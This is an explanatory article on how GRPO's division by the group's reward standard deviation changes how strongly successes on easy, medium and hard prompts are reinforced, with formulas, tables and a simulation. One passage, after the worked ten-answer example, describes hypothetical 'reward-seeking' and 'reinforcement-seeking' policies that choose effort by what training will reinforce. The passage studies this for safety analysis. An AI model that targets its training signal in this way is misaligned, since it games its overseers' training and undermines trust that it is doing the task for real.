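# Standard-deviation scaling in group-relative training: which successes are reinforced most

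## How group-relative training turns rewards into reinforcement

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm for training large language models. Developers use it mostly on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems with known results or coding problems with tests. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the program scores them. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and answers that scored below it less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation affects how much the model learns from prompts that are easy or hard for it, and researchers disagree about whether to keep this step.

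### The training loop

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, reduce this family of methods to four steps. A trainer picks prompts from a collection, has the model generate a set of answers to each, has an outside source label the answers good or bad, and fine-tunes the model on the labelled answers. On checkable tasks, the outside source is a checker, a program that returns a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. For mathematics, the checker typically compares the final result with a stored answer, and for code it runs the tests. It does not grade the reasoning, so a correct result reached by a wrong argument also earns 1.

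The model in this loop is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible answer to a prompt a probability. The policy samples its answers from these probabilities, so ten attempts at one problem can produce seven successes and three failures. The *success rate* p of a prompt is the probability that the checker marks the policy's answer correct. It changes as the policy trains, so a problem that is hard at the start, with p near 0, may be easy a thousand updates later. The answers that the policy gives to one prompt in one training step form a *group* of size G, and an answer's *siblings* are the other answers in its group.

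Group-relative training has a model attempt the same problem several times so that it can move the model towards the successful attempts and away from the failed ones. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) illustrates this with a model that attempts one problem eight times. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, there is no contrast to learn from. Davis and Recht also point out that when neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, no refinement of the algorithm will get training started.

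### From a score to a change in the policy

Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Training aims to raise the average reward, which is the sum over all possible answers of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y)$. Nobody can compute that sum for a language model, because the possible answers are far too many. A step of calculus gets round the problem. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

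$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y) \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own answers, and a trainer can estimate it from a handful of samples. Ronald Williams published the resulting algorithm, REINFORCE, in 1992. Its successors for language models mostly keep the same form of update:

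$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta + \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

Moving the parameters along the gradient of the log-probability makes answer $y_i$ more likely. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the overall step size. The update raises the answer's probability if the *advantage* $A_i$ is positive and lowers it if $A_i$ is negative. The size of $A_i$ sets how strong this effect is.

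In the simplest version, the advantage is the reward, so every success is reinforced with strength 1 and failures have no effect. Most algorithms first subtract a *baseline* from the reward, a number $b$ that may depend on the prompt but not on the answer. This doesn't change the average update. The probabilities of all possible answers always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0, and the baseline only multiplies this sum. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a one-line proof.

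The baseline usually reduces noise in the update. Take a toy policy with two possible answers, one right (reward 1) and one wrong (reward 0), each with probability one half, and a single parameter, the log-odds of the right answer. The gradient of the log-probability is then +0.5 for the right answer and −0.5 for the wrong one. Without a baseline, a sampled success contributes 0.5 to the update and a sampled failure contributes 0, for an average of 0.25. With a baseline of 0.5, a success contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and a failure contributes (−0.5) × (−0.5) = 0.25. The average is the same, but the update no longer depends on which answer is sampled. With real policies, some noise always remains.

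### Where the baseline comes from

A natural baseline is the average reward that the policy earns on the prompt, which nobody knows in advance. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that most language-model training used before GRPO, trains a second network, called a value model, to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and its collaborators, introduced GRPO to do without a value model, for two reasons. A value model is typically about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also awkward to train, because it has to be accurate at every token (a word or piece of a word) of an answer, while the reward usually arrives only at the last one.

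GRPO takes its baseline from the group. For rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i \;=\; \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \delta},$$

and every token of the answer receives the same value. The standard deviation in the denominator is the group's *spread*. *DeepSeekMath* prints the formula without the small constant $\delta$, which implementations add; *AgentMath* (2025), a paper on training models to use tools in mathematics, explains it as a guard for numerical stability. The guard matters in a *unanimous group*, where all the rewards are equal. There the numerator and the spread are both zero, and $\delta$ turns an undefined 0/0 into a plain 0, so the group teaches nothing. In a mixed group a tiny constant has no visible effect. A large one would, as Davis and Recht show: the bigger the constant, the more GRPO behaves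 like an algorithm that never divided at all.

The group mean includes the reward of the answer being evaluated, but using it as a baseline doesn't distort the relative weight of different prompts in the average update. Bay and Yearick prove that an answer's distance from the group mean is always (G − 1)/G times its distance from the mean of the other answers in the group, which is a proper baseline. This factor is the same for every answer and prompt, so a slightly higher learning rate cancels it. Dividing by the spread does change the relative weight of prompts, and no learning rate can cancel that because the spread differs from one group to the next.

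Dividing by the standard deviation was more useful in the original setting, where the rewards had no natural unit. *DeepSeekMath* trained a model of 7 billion parameters on about 144,000 questions, with 64 answers to each, and the rewards came from a reward model, a network trained to score answers. If all of these scores doubled, their mean and standard deviation would double too, and the advantages would stay the same. In a group of two, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes, the division keeps only the information about which answer scored higher. A checker that returns 1 or 0 already has a fixed scale, so this reason for dividing mostly disappears.

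*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used the same algorithm, with its formula unchanged, on rewards from programs that check answers. Its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from a base model with no supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. Training ran for 10,400 updates, each using 32 questions with 16 answers per question. Accuracy on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies learn to score well on them without doing the work. The reward combined one component for a correct answer with another for the required format, so it was not strictly 1 or 0. Most of the theory assumes a strictly 1-or-0 reward, which is the simplest case to analyse.

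Division by the standard deviation has remained in use beyond its original setting. In November 2026 the *Tournament* paper still described it as part of standard GRPO, though the paper omitted it from its own experiments.

### Equal rewards, unequal reinforcement

Reward is the signal the checker returns, and *reinforcement* is how far training then raises the probability of an answer, or of the disposition that produced it. *DeepSeekMath* already distinguished the two in its general scheme for comparing training methods, in which a reward function supplies the signal and the algorithm turns it into a "gradient coefficient" that sets the size of the penalty or reinforcement. Two methods can therefore share a reward function and still reinforce the same answer by different amounts.

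A single method can reinforce two answers with the same reward by different amounts. Suppose a policy gives ten answers to an easy problem and nine are correct. The mean reward is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.9)/0.3, or one third. On a hard problem, only one answer in ten is correct. The mean is now 0.1 and the standard deviation is still 0.3, so the correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.1)/0.3, or 3. Correct answers to both problems receive a reward of 1, but the update multiplies the gradient of the one to the hard problem by a number nine times as large.

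The ninefold gap comes from subtracting the mean, because a success is further above the mean when successes are rare. The two advantages were already 0.1 and 0.9 before the division. Both groups have the same spread, so the division multiplied both advantages by 3.33 and left their ratio unchanged. The division changes the ratio between two groups' advantages only when their spreads differ. In an evenly split group, for instance, the spread is 0.5, so the division multiplies the advantages by only 2.

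The advantage is the main factor in reinforcement without being the whole of it. For a small step, an answer's own term in the update raises its log-probability by about

$$\frac{\eta}{G}\,A_i\,\big\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\big\rVert^2,$$

so the length of the gradient counts as well. In the toy policy with two answers, the gradient for the right answer is 1 − p, which shrinks towards zero as the policy becomes sure of it. The terms of the siblings also matter, because answers that share words or methods share parameters. If the nine correct answers to the easy problem all use one method, nine pushes of one third fall on that method, and together they come to 3, the same total as the single push on the hard problem. An individual answer can receive weak reinforcement while the disposition behind it receives a good deal.

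The difference between reward and reinforcement would matter in practice if a policy came to aim at one or the other. A policy is a *reward-seeker* if it chooses actions for the reward they will be given, and a *reinforcement-seeker* if it chooses them for how strongly training will reinforce them.

OpenAI uses "reward-seeking" in much this sense, for a model that represents its grader and conditions its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the reasons for taking reward-seekers seriously apply equally to policies that pursue high reinforcement on each action, and to several related kinds of policy. Neither definition requires the policy to work out advantages as it goes. In one of the essay's cases, most of the reasoning can be cached, and the policy need only behave as though it wanted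 the relevant quantity. The update doesn't require such an aim either, because it strengthens whatever computation produced the answer, whether or not that computation had anything to do with reward.

On any single prompt, a reward-seeker and a reinforcement-seeker would both try to succeed, because a success always gets a higher advantage than a failure when the siblings' results are held fixed. They could differ in which prompts they put limited effort into. One more success is worth 1 to a reward-seeker on any prompt, but its value to a reinforcement-seeker depends on how the siblings did and on the advantage a failure would have received. The advantage of 3 on the hard problem is therefore not enough to show that hard problems deserve the effort.

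### Other terms that shape the update

Full implementations of GRPO have further parts, including *clipping*, which comes from PPO. A trainer often makes several updates from one batch of answers, and the policy drifts away from the version that wrote them. The algorithm tracks the ratio between an answer's new and old probability, in most versions token by token. Once that ratio moves past a set limit in the direction the advantage favours, the term stops contributing to the gradient. Redwood Research gives the usual limit as around 20% and notes that, beyond some point, a higher return therefore brings no more reinforcement. The limit varies widely. *DeepSeek-R1* used a clip setting of 10 for the first reinforcement-learning stage of its main model, which lets a probability grow elevenfold before it is clipped. It warned that low settings cut off the gradient for many tokens and high ones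 risk instability.

The objective in *DeepSeekMath* also divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so each token of a 500-token answer gets four times the weight of a token in a 2,000-token answer with the same advantage. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the incorrect ones. Its variant, Dr. GRPO, drops both the division by length and the division by the spread. Many versions also add a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually an earlier copy of the policy. *DeepSeekMath* used a coefficient of 0.04 for this penalty and *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001, while *AgentMath* left the penalty out to encourage exploration.

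All of these can cause two answers with equal advantages to be reinforced unequally. But none of them enters the formula for the advantage, and clipping has no effect in the first update after sampling, when the new and old probabilities are still identical. Bay and Yearick set clipping and the drift penalty aside for these reasons. The comparisons below do the same and also hold answer length fixed, so any difference in reinforcement comes from the rewards in the group and from what the algorithm subtracts and divides by.

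## What each success and failure is worth in a group of eight answers

When the checker returns only 1 or 0, an answer's advantage depends on the answer's own result, the group size G and the number k of correct answers in the group. The mean reward is k/G and the spread is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Subtracting the one and dividing by the other gives

$$A_{\text{success}} = \frac{1-k/G}{\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = \frac{-k/G}{\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

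These formulas hold for groups that contain both successes and failures. If all the answers succeed or all fail, every advantage is 0. The formulas reproduce the earlier example of ten answers, where a lone success got √9 = 3 and each of nine successes got √(1/9) = 1/3.

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale of the rewards, as Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) note in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, so a trainer can't give a prompt more weight by scaling up its rewards. Rewarding correct answers with 10 on one prompt and 1 on another would produce the same advantages as rewarding both with 1. Without the division, the tenfold reward would make the advantages ten times as large.

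### The advantages with and without the division

For a group of eight, a common size in published experiments, the advantages are as follows.

| Correct answers (k) | Spread | Success, divided | Failure, divided | Success, undivided | Failure, undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.750 | −0.250 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 1.29 | −0.77 | 0.625 | −0.375 |
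| 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.500 | −0.500 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.77 | −1.29 | 0.375 | −0.625 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.250 | −0.750 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.125 | −0.875 |

A lone success gets seven times the advantage of each success in a group with seven, whether the advantage is divided by the standard deviation (2.65 against 0.38) or not (0.875 against 0.125). As in the example of ten answers, the two groups have the same standard deviation, so the factor of seven comes entirely from subtracting the mean.

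Dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the advantages on medium prompts relative to those on hard and easy ones, because an evenly split group has a larger spread than a lopsided one. With the division, a lone success gets 2.65 times the advantage of each success in a group with four, up from 1.75 times without it. Each success in a group with four gets 2.65 times the advantage of each success in a group with seven, down from 4 times. The division is often described as a boost for rare successes, but this is true only relative to medium prompts. A lone success gets 7 times the advantage of each success in a group with seven, with or without the division.

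Failures follow the same pattern as successes, with the sign reversed. A lone failure among seven successes gets an advantage of −2.65, the same size as a lone success gets, while each of seven failures gets only −0.38.

Group size matters more when the trainer divides by the standard deviation. A lone success has an advantage of $\sqrt{G-1}$ with the division and (G − 1)/G without it. These are 3.87 and 0.94 in a group of 16, and 7.94 and 0.98 in a group of 64, the size *DeepSeekMath* uses. The divided advantage keeps growing with group size, while the undivided one never exceeds 1. No number in a set of G can lie more than $\sqrt{G-1}$ standard deviations from the set's mean, so a lone success gets the largest advantage that any answer in a group of that size can get with the division, even when rewards aren't limited to 1 and 0.

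Dividing by the spread doesn't change the balance between prompts in groups of two or three answers. Every mixed group of two has a spread of 0.5 and every mixed group of three has one of 0.47, so for a given group size the division multiplies all advantages by the same number, as changing the learning rate would. Mixed groups differ in spread only when they have four or more answers.

Training code can give slightly smaller advantages than the table. The open-source training library verl computes the spread with a PyTorch function that by default divides the sum of squared deviations by G − 1 instead of G. The result, called the *sample* standard deviation, is about 7% larger for eight answers, so a lone success gets 2.47 instead of 2.65. Every other advantage shrinks by the same factor, so the ratios in the table stay the same.

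### How far a whole group moves the policy

Each advantage applies to a single answer, so a large advantage doesn't imply a large update. In a group of eight, a lone success gets 2.65, while the four successes in an evenly split group get 1.00 each, or 4 in total. In general, the $k$ successes together receive $\sqrt{k(G-k)}$, and the failures together receive the negative of that amount. *$V_0$* (2026) and *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) add up the absolute values and get $2\sqrt{k(G-k)}$. For eight answers, this total is 5.3 with one success and 8 with four.

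Bay and Yearick turn this sum into an exact statement about the update. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average log-probability gradient of the correct answers in the group, and $\bar s_-$ that of the incorrect ones. Every correct answer has the same advantage, and so does every incorrect one, so the update for the prompt collapses to

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) \;=\; \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar s_+ - \bar s_-\big).$$

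The fraction on the right is the spread. After GRPO divides every reward by the spread, the update as a whole is proportional to the spread. This is called the *group-standard-deviation identity*. Without the division, the update is proportional to the spread squared. The identity holds exactly for any group size and any policy, as long as the rewards are 1 or 0 and the policy has not been updated since it generated the answers.

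In a group of eight answers, the multiplier on the contrast $\bar s_+ - \bar s_-$ is 0.33 with one success, rises to 0.50 with four, and falls back to 0.33 with seven. Without division by the standard deviation, it rises from 0.11 to 0.25 and falls back to 0.11. Among mixed groups, those with one success have the largest positive advantage and the smallest multiplier.

Some researchers conclude from this multiplier that GRPO gives too little weight to hard and easy prompts. In *DisCO*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) rewrite GRPO's objective as a contrast between correct and incorrect answers, weighted for each question by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate. The weight peaks at a success rate of one half and vanishes at 0 and 1. They argue that training should take advantage of a correct solution found once in ten attempts, and that GRPO fails to do so. *MCPO* (2026) uses the same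 formula and calls the result a "severe misallocation". Liu and colleagues had made the opposite complaint when they proposed Dr. GRPO, which was that dividing by the standard deviation gives too much weight to questions that are too easy or too hard.

Both complaints start from correct algebra. Comparing them requires knowing how the update changes the success rate, which depends on how much credit or penalty each answer receives.

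### What an answer has at stake

Take one answer and hold its siblings' results fixed. Suppose s of the seven siblings are correct. If the answer is correct too, the group has s + 1 successes. If it is wrong, the group has s. The success-failure gap is the difference between the advantages in these two cases:

$$\text{gap}_s \;=\; \sqrt{\frac{G-s-1}{s+1}} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{s}{G-s}}.$$

This comes from a more general formula by Davis and Recht, which gives an answer one weight if it succeeds and another if it fails. Both weights depend on how many of the other answers in the group succeeded.

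| Correct siblings (s) | If the answer succeeds | If it fails | Gap, divided | Gap, undivided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 | 0 | 2.65 | 0.875 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.38 | 2.11 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 1.29 | −0.58 | 1.87 | 0.875 |
| 3 | 1.00 | −0.77 | 1.77 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.77 | −1.00 | 1.77 | 0.875 |
| 5 | 0.58 | −1.29 | 1.87 | 0.875 |
| 6 | 0.38 | −1.73 | 2.11 | 0.875 |
| 7 | 0 | −2.65 | 2.65 | 0.875 |

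The gap between a success and a failure is the same in the first and last rows, but for different reasons. When the other seven answers all fail, a success gets an advantage of 2.65, while a failure gets 0 because all eight answers then have the same result. When the other seven all succeed, a success gets 0 and a failure gets −2.65. Any single success on an easy prompt therefore gets almost no positive reinforcement, but the gap between success and failure is as large as on a hard prompt.

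Without division by the standard deviation, the gap between an answer's advantage if it succeeds and its advantage if it fails is always 0.875. Each extra correct sibling raises the group mean by one eighth, which lowers both advantages by one eighth. Subtracting the mean therefore gives a rare success seven times the advantage of a common one but leaves the gap the same on every prompt. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the gap depend on difficulty, and the gap is larger on very easy and very hard prompts.

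The effect is modest for a group of eight, where the gap at the ends is about one and a half times the gap in the middle. This ratio grows with group size, because the gap at the ends is $\sqrt{G-1}$ while the gap in the middle stays below 2. It is about two for 16 answers and about four for 64.

Implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, which reduces the ratio between the ends and the middle. The effect is negligible at verl's default of one millionth. For eight answers, a constant of 0.1 would reduce the ratio from 1.49 to 1.38, and a constant of 1 would reduce it to 1.12.

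### From the gap to the difficulty weight

The gap depends on the siblings' results, which vary from one group to the next. To find the weight that training gives to a prompt on average, Davis and Recht first fix the number of correct siblings. Write $b_s$ for the advantage the answer gets by succeeding and $a_s$ for the one it gets by failing. Averaged over everything the policy might have written, the answer's term in the update is

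$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,A(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;=\; b_s\,\nabla_\theta p + a_s\,\nabla_\theta(1-p) \;=\; (b_s-a_s)\,\nabla_\theta p.$$

The first step uses the same calculus as REINFORCE. The probability gradients of all the correct answers sum to the gradient of the success rate p, and those of all the incorrect answers sum to the gradient of 1 − p. These two gradients are equal and opposite, so only the difference between the two advantages, the gap, affects the result.

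The siblings are independent samples from the same policy, so the number of correct ones follows a binomial distribution. Averaging over it gives the difficulty weight:

$$w_G(p) \;=\; \sum_{s=0}^{G-1} \text{gap}_s \binom{G-1}{s}\,p^s(1-p)^{G-1-s}.$$

The average update for a prompt with success rate $p$ is $w_G(p)\,\nabla_\theta p$. If one prompt has twice the weight of another, a small rise in its success rate counts twice as much in training. Without dividing by the standard deviation, every gap is (G − 1)/G, so the weight is the same for every prompt and the average update follows the gradient of the plain success rate. With the division, the weight is U-shaped in $p$ and approaches $\sqrt{G-1}$ as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) derives an equivalent formula for the divided rule from the group's total update.

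| Success rate | Undivided, G = 8 | Divided, G = 8 | Divided, very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 0.875 | 2.61 | 10.05 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.875 | 2.47 | 4.59 |
| 10% or 90% | 0.875 | 2.33 | 3.33 |
| 30% or 70% | 0.875 | 1.96 | 2.18 |
| 50% | 0.875 | 1.86 | 2.00 |

In very large groups, the spread settles at its theoretical value of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the weight becomes

$$w_\infty(p) \;=\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

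Most discussions of how GRPO treats difficulty use this limiting formula, which exaggerates the effect for the group sizes people train with. The formula gives a prompt with a 5% success rate 2.3 times the weight of one at 50%. With eight answers, it has only 1.3 times the weight, and no prompt can reach 1.5 times the weight of one at 50%.

The shortfall arises because small groups often miss the rare result. At a success rate of 5%, about 66% of groups of eight contain no correct answer and produce no update, and another 28% contain exactly one. The lone success gets 2.65, since the measured spread can't fall below 0.33 in a mixed group. Bay and Yearick calculate the fraction of the large-group update that a finite group delivers on average: for eight answers it is 93% at a success rate of one half and 54% at 5%. To first order the missing fraction is

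$$\frac{1}{8\,G\,p(1-p)}.$$

A group needs 11 answers to reach 95% of the limit if the policy solves the prompt half the time, and 69 if it solves the prompt 5% of the time. The approximation is poor for success rates near 0% or 100%, where the answers in a group often all get the same result. At a success rate of 5% with eight answers, it gives 67%, while the exact value is 54%.

### Why the same update looks too small and too large

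The difficulty weight makes it possible to compare the two complaints about GRPO. In a large group the average update is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times the contrast between correct and incorrect answers, as Li and colleagues say. It is also $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ times the gradient of the success rate. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2026), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, supply the step that links these expressions. The average log-probability gradient of a correct answer is $\nabla_\theta p / p$, and that of an incorrect answer is $-\nabla_\theta p/(1-p)$. Their difference is

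$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p} + \frac{\nabla_\theta p}{1-p} \;=\; \frac{\nabla_\theta p}{p(1-p)}.$$

Multiplying this by $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ gives $\nabla_\theta p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The two weights describe one update in different units.

In the toy policy, whose single parameter is the log-odds of the right answer, the contrast is always 1, so the average update to the log-odds equals the multiplier. In a large group with the division, this update is 0.22 on a hard prompt with a 5% success rate and 0.50 on a medium prompt with a 50% success rate. The parameter moves less on the hard prompt, which is Li and colleagues' point. Without the division, the updates would be 0.05 and 0.25. The division therefore raises the hard prompt's update from 19% of the medium prompt's to 44%, which is the effect Liu and colleagues object to.

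They disagree about what counts as treating prompts equally. Li and colleagues treat equal weight on every contrast as neutral, and by that standard GRPO gives too little weight to prompts with very high or very low success rates. Liu and colleagues in effect count each percentage point of success rate the same, which implies that GRPO gives those prompts too much weight. This second standard has a plain interpretation, because the average success rate over the prompts is the average reward. The difficulty weight is also based on it.

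By *DisCO*'s standard, dropping the division by the standard deviation makes the imbalance between questions worse, although the paper says that it mitigates it. *DisCO* finds that Dr. GRPO has a question weight of p(1 − p). Relative to its peak, that weight falls off faster towards the extremes than GRPO's does. At a success rate of 5%, it is 19% of its peak, compared with 44% for GRPO. *DisCO*'s own remedy removes the question weight altogether, which is a change in the opposite direction from Dr. GRPO. It amounts to dividing by the variance p(1 − p), and it puts a weight of 1/(p(1 − p)) on a small rise in the success rate. That weight is 21 for a prompt at 5% and 4 for a prompt at 50%.

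### The objective behind the weights

A training rule whose average update is $w(p)\,\nabla_\theta p$ climbs a particular function of the success rate, namely the one whose slope is w. For the undivided rule this function is p itself, up to a constant factor. For GRPO in the large-group limit it is

$$h(p) \;=\; 2\arcsin\sqrt{p}, \qquad h'(p)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

Davis and Recht derive this result, as do Thrampoulidis and colleagues and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). All three simplify the formula by replacing the group's measured mean and spread with their theoretical values. The formula also assumes that the answers come from the current policy, so it describes the direction of an update made immediately after sampling. The objective in *DeepSeekMath* differs because it includes clipping and covers repeated updates on old answers.

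Okonkwo and colleagues interpret the arcsine as a distance along an arc. As the success rate p goes from 0 to 1, the point $(\sqrt{1-p}, \sqrt{p})$ travels along a quarter of a circle with radius 1, and $\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ is the distance it has covered. GRPO in a large group gives equal weight to equal distances on this arc. Raising a success rate from 0 to 10% covers about 20% of the arc, as does raising one from 90% to 100%, while raising one from 45% to 55% covers about 6%. The undivided rule gives all three improvements equal weight because each raises the success rate by 10 percentage points.

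With eight answers the differences are much smaller. When the exact weight for G = 8 is integrated, raising the success rate from 0 to 10% accounts for about 12% of the total, and raising it from 45% to 55% accounts for about 9%. In Okonkwo and colleagues' terms, the weight along the arc is uniform except for a ramp at each end, where groups are often unanimous and the average update shrinks. Each ramp is about $1/\sqrt{G}$ wide, so with eight answers the ramps cover a substantial part of the arc.

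Statisticians knew this transform long before anyone trained language models. The sampling error of a success rate estimated from G attempts depends on the true rate. With eight attempts, the standard error is 0.18 at a true rate of 50% and 0.08 at 5%. Taking the arcsine of the square root of the observed rate makes the error roughly the same at every true rate, except very close to 0 and 1, so it is called a variance-stabilising transform. GRPO in effect measures progress on a prompt in units of that prompt's sampling noise. Thrampoulidis and colleagues point out the connection and leave open whether it makes training more stable.

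The formula also doesn't show that the arcsine is worth maximising. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer it, or any other such transform, to the plain success rate. All of these functions increase with p, so they have the same best policy on a single prompt, and a policy flexible enough to solve every prompt would maximise all of them at once. Davis and Recht compare the choice to choosing between two standard loss functions for classifiers, neither of which is best for every task.

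The transform can change the outcome when prompts compete, because an update that helps with one prompt may hurt another or use up training time that the other needed. Suppose an update could raise the success rate either by three percentage points on a prompt at 5% or by five points on a prompt at 50%. The undivided rule favours the second, larger gain. GRPO in a very large group favours the first, because 3 × 4.59 is more than 5 × 2.00. With eight answers, GRPO favours the second, because 3 × 2.47 is less than 5 × 1.86.

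## Where the training signal goes across 215,608 maths problems

The difficulty weight describes one prompt at a time, so the overall effect of dividing by the spread depends on how many prompts the policy finds very easy or very hard. Bay and Yearick calculate this effect for Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 competition and textbook problems. Each problem comes with a solve rate, the fraction of 64 attempts that Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, got right. They treat this fraction as a policy's success rate at one moment, so the result shows where an update would go at that moment rather than over a training run. Llama solved 7.2% of the problems on every attempt and 4.0% on none, and its solve rates on the rest varied widely.

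To compare the two rules, Bay and Yearick add up the multipliers on the contrast between correct and incorrect answers, which assumes that the contrast is equally large for every prompt. In very large groups, prompts with a solve rate below 10% or above 90% receive 13.9% of the total without division by the standard deviation and 24.7% with it. The share for prompts with solve rates between 40% and 60% falls from 22.8% to 17.5%. The extra signal goes both to problems that Llama almost always solves and to those it almost never solves.

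With groups of eight, most of this shift disappears. In a simulated run, Bay and Yearick measured the share for extreme prompts at 14.3% without the division and 17.0% with it, a gain of 2.7 percentage points instead of 10.8.

### Why small groups shrink the shift

Extreme prompts often produce unanimous groups. If the answers are independent, a group is unanimous with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

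For eight answers, this exceeds one half when the success rate is below about 8% or above about 92%. Averaging this over Big-Math gives the following shares.

| Answers per group | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous groups | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

Drawing groups of eight from the 64 recorded attempts gives almost the same figure, 43%. Bay and Yearick add that 11.2% of the problems would yield unanimous groups at any size, because Llama solved them either always or never. That share is probably too high, because a problem with a true success rate of 1% has a 53% chance of producing 64 failures in a row, and a large enough group would sometimes include a success.

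Unanimous groups are equally common under both rules, so their frequency alone can't explain why only the divided rule loses signal at the extremes. The spread within mixed groups explains the rest. At a success rate of 5%, about 34% of groups of eight are mixed. Each of these has an observed success rate of at least 12.5%, so its spread is larger than the prompt's true spread. Without the division, the multiplier is the square of the spread, which in these mixed groups averages 2.6 times its large-group value. Multiplying 2.6 by 34% gives seven eighths, the same fraction as for every other prompt. With the division, the multiplier is the spread itself, which averages 1.6 times its large-group value. Multiplying 1.6 by 34% gives the 54% of the large-group update mentioned earlier, compared with 93% for a prompt at 50%.

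Only the undivided rule compensates exactly for its unanimous groups. Its share of 13.9% should therefore also be the same for any group size. The slightly higher 14.3% must come from some other feature of the simulation, such as its smaller sample of prompts.

### The simulated run

The simulation uses 6,000 prompts, each with its own copy of the one-parameter toy policy, instead of a language model. Bay and Yearick drew the starting success rates from Big-Math and ran 150 training steps, sampling a fresh group of eight for every prompt at each step. Progress on one prompt has no effect on the others, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for all prompts. Bay and Yearick name a full language-model run as the natural next test.

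The quarter of prompts that started out hardest reached an average success rate of 0.99 with standard-deviation scaling and 0.88 without it. A third rule, from the open-source training system DAPO, did better still. It keeps sampling until it can replace each unanimous group with a mixed one. This made it the fastest of the three, but it needed 3.5 times as many samples.

The gap between 0.99 and 0.88 probably overstates the effect of favouring hard prompts. The standard deviation of 0-or-1 rewards is at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every advantage in a group with both successes and failures. At equal learning rates and with groups of eight, this makes the average update 2.8 times as large at a success rate of 5% and 2.1 times as large at 50%. Most of the speedup on hard prompts therefore applies to all prompts, and a higher learning rate would also have provided it. Unless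 the learning rates compensated for this, the simulation combines the effect of larger updates with the effect of distributing them differently between prompts.

The share of unanimous groups rose towards one during the simulation as more prompts became easy. The formula tracked this rise with an R² of 0.999. This confirms the algebra, but close agreement was expected because the simulation draws its answers independently, as the formula assumes.

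### Unanimous groups in real training

Language models also produce many unanimous groups. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of a standard GRPO run with eight answers per group on MATH, a widely used set of competition problems. Of 16,882 recorded steps, 9,922 (58.8%) had a spread of zero. The share grew from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late, and the model wrote more than 46 million tokens in groups that gave no reward signal. The overall 58.8% is higher than the 44% for Big-Math, but the two aren't closely comparable, since the problems differ and the 44% describes a fixed model. The log of DAPO's run shows a similar rise in the number of prompts with only correct answers.

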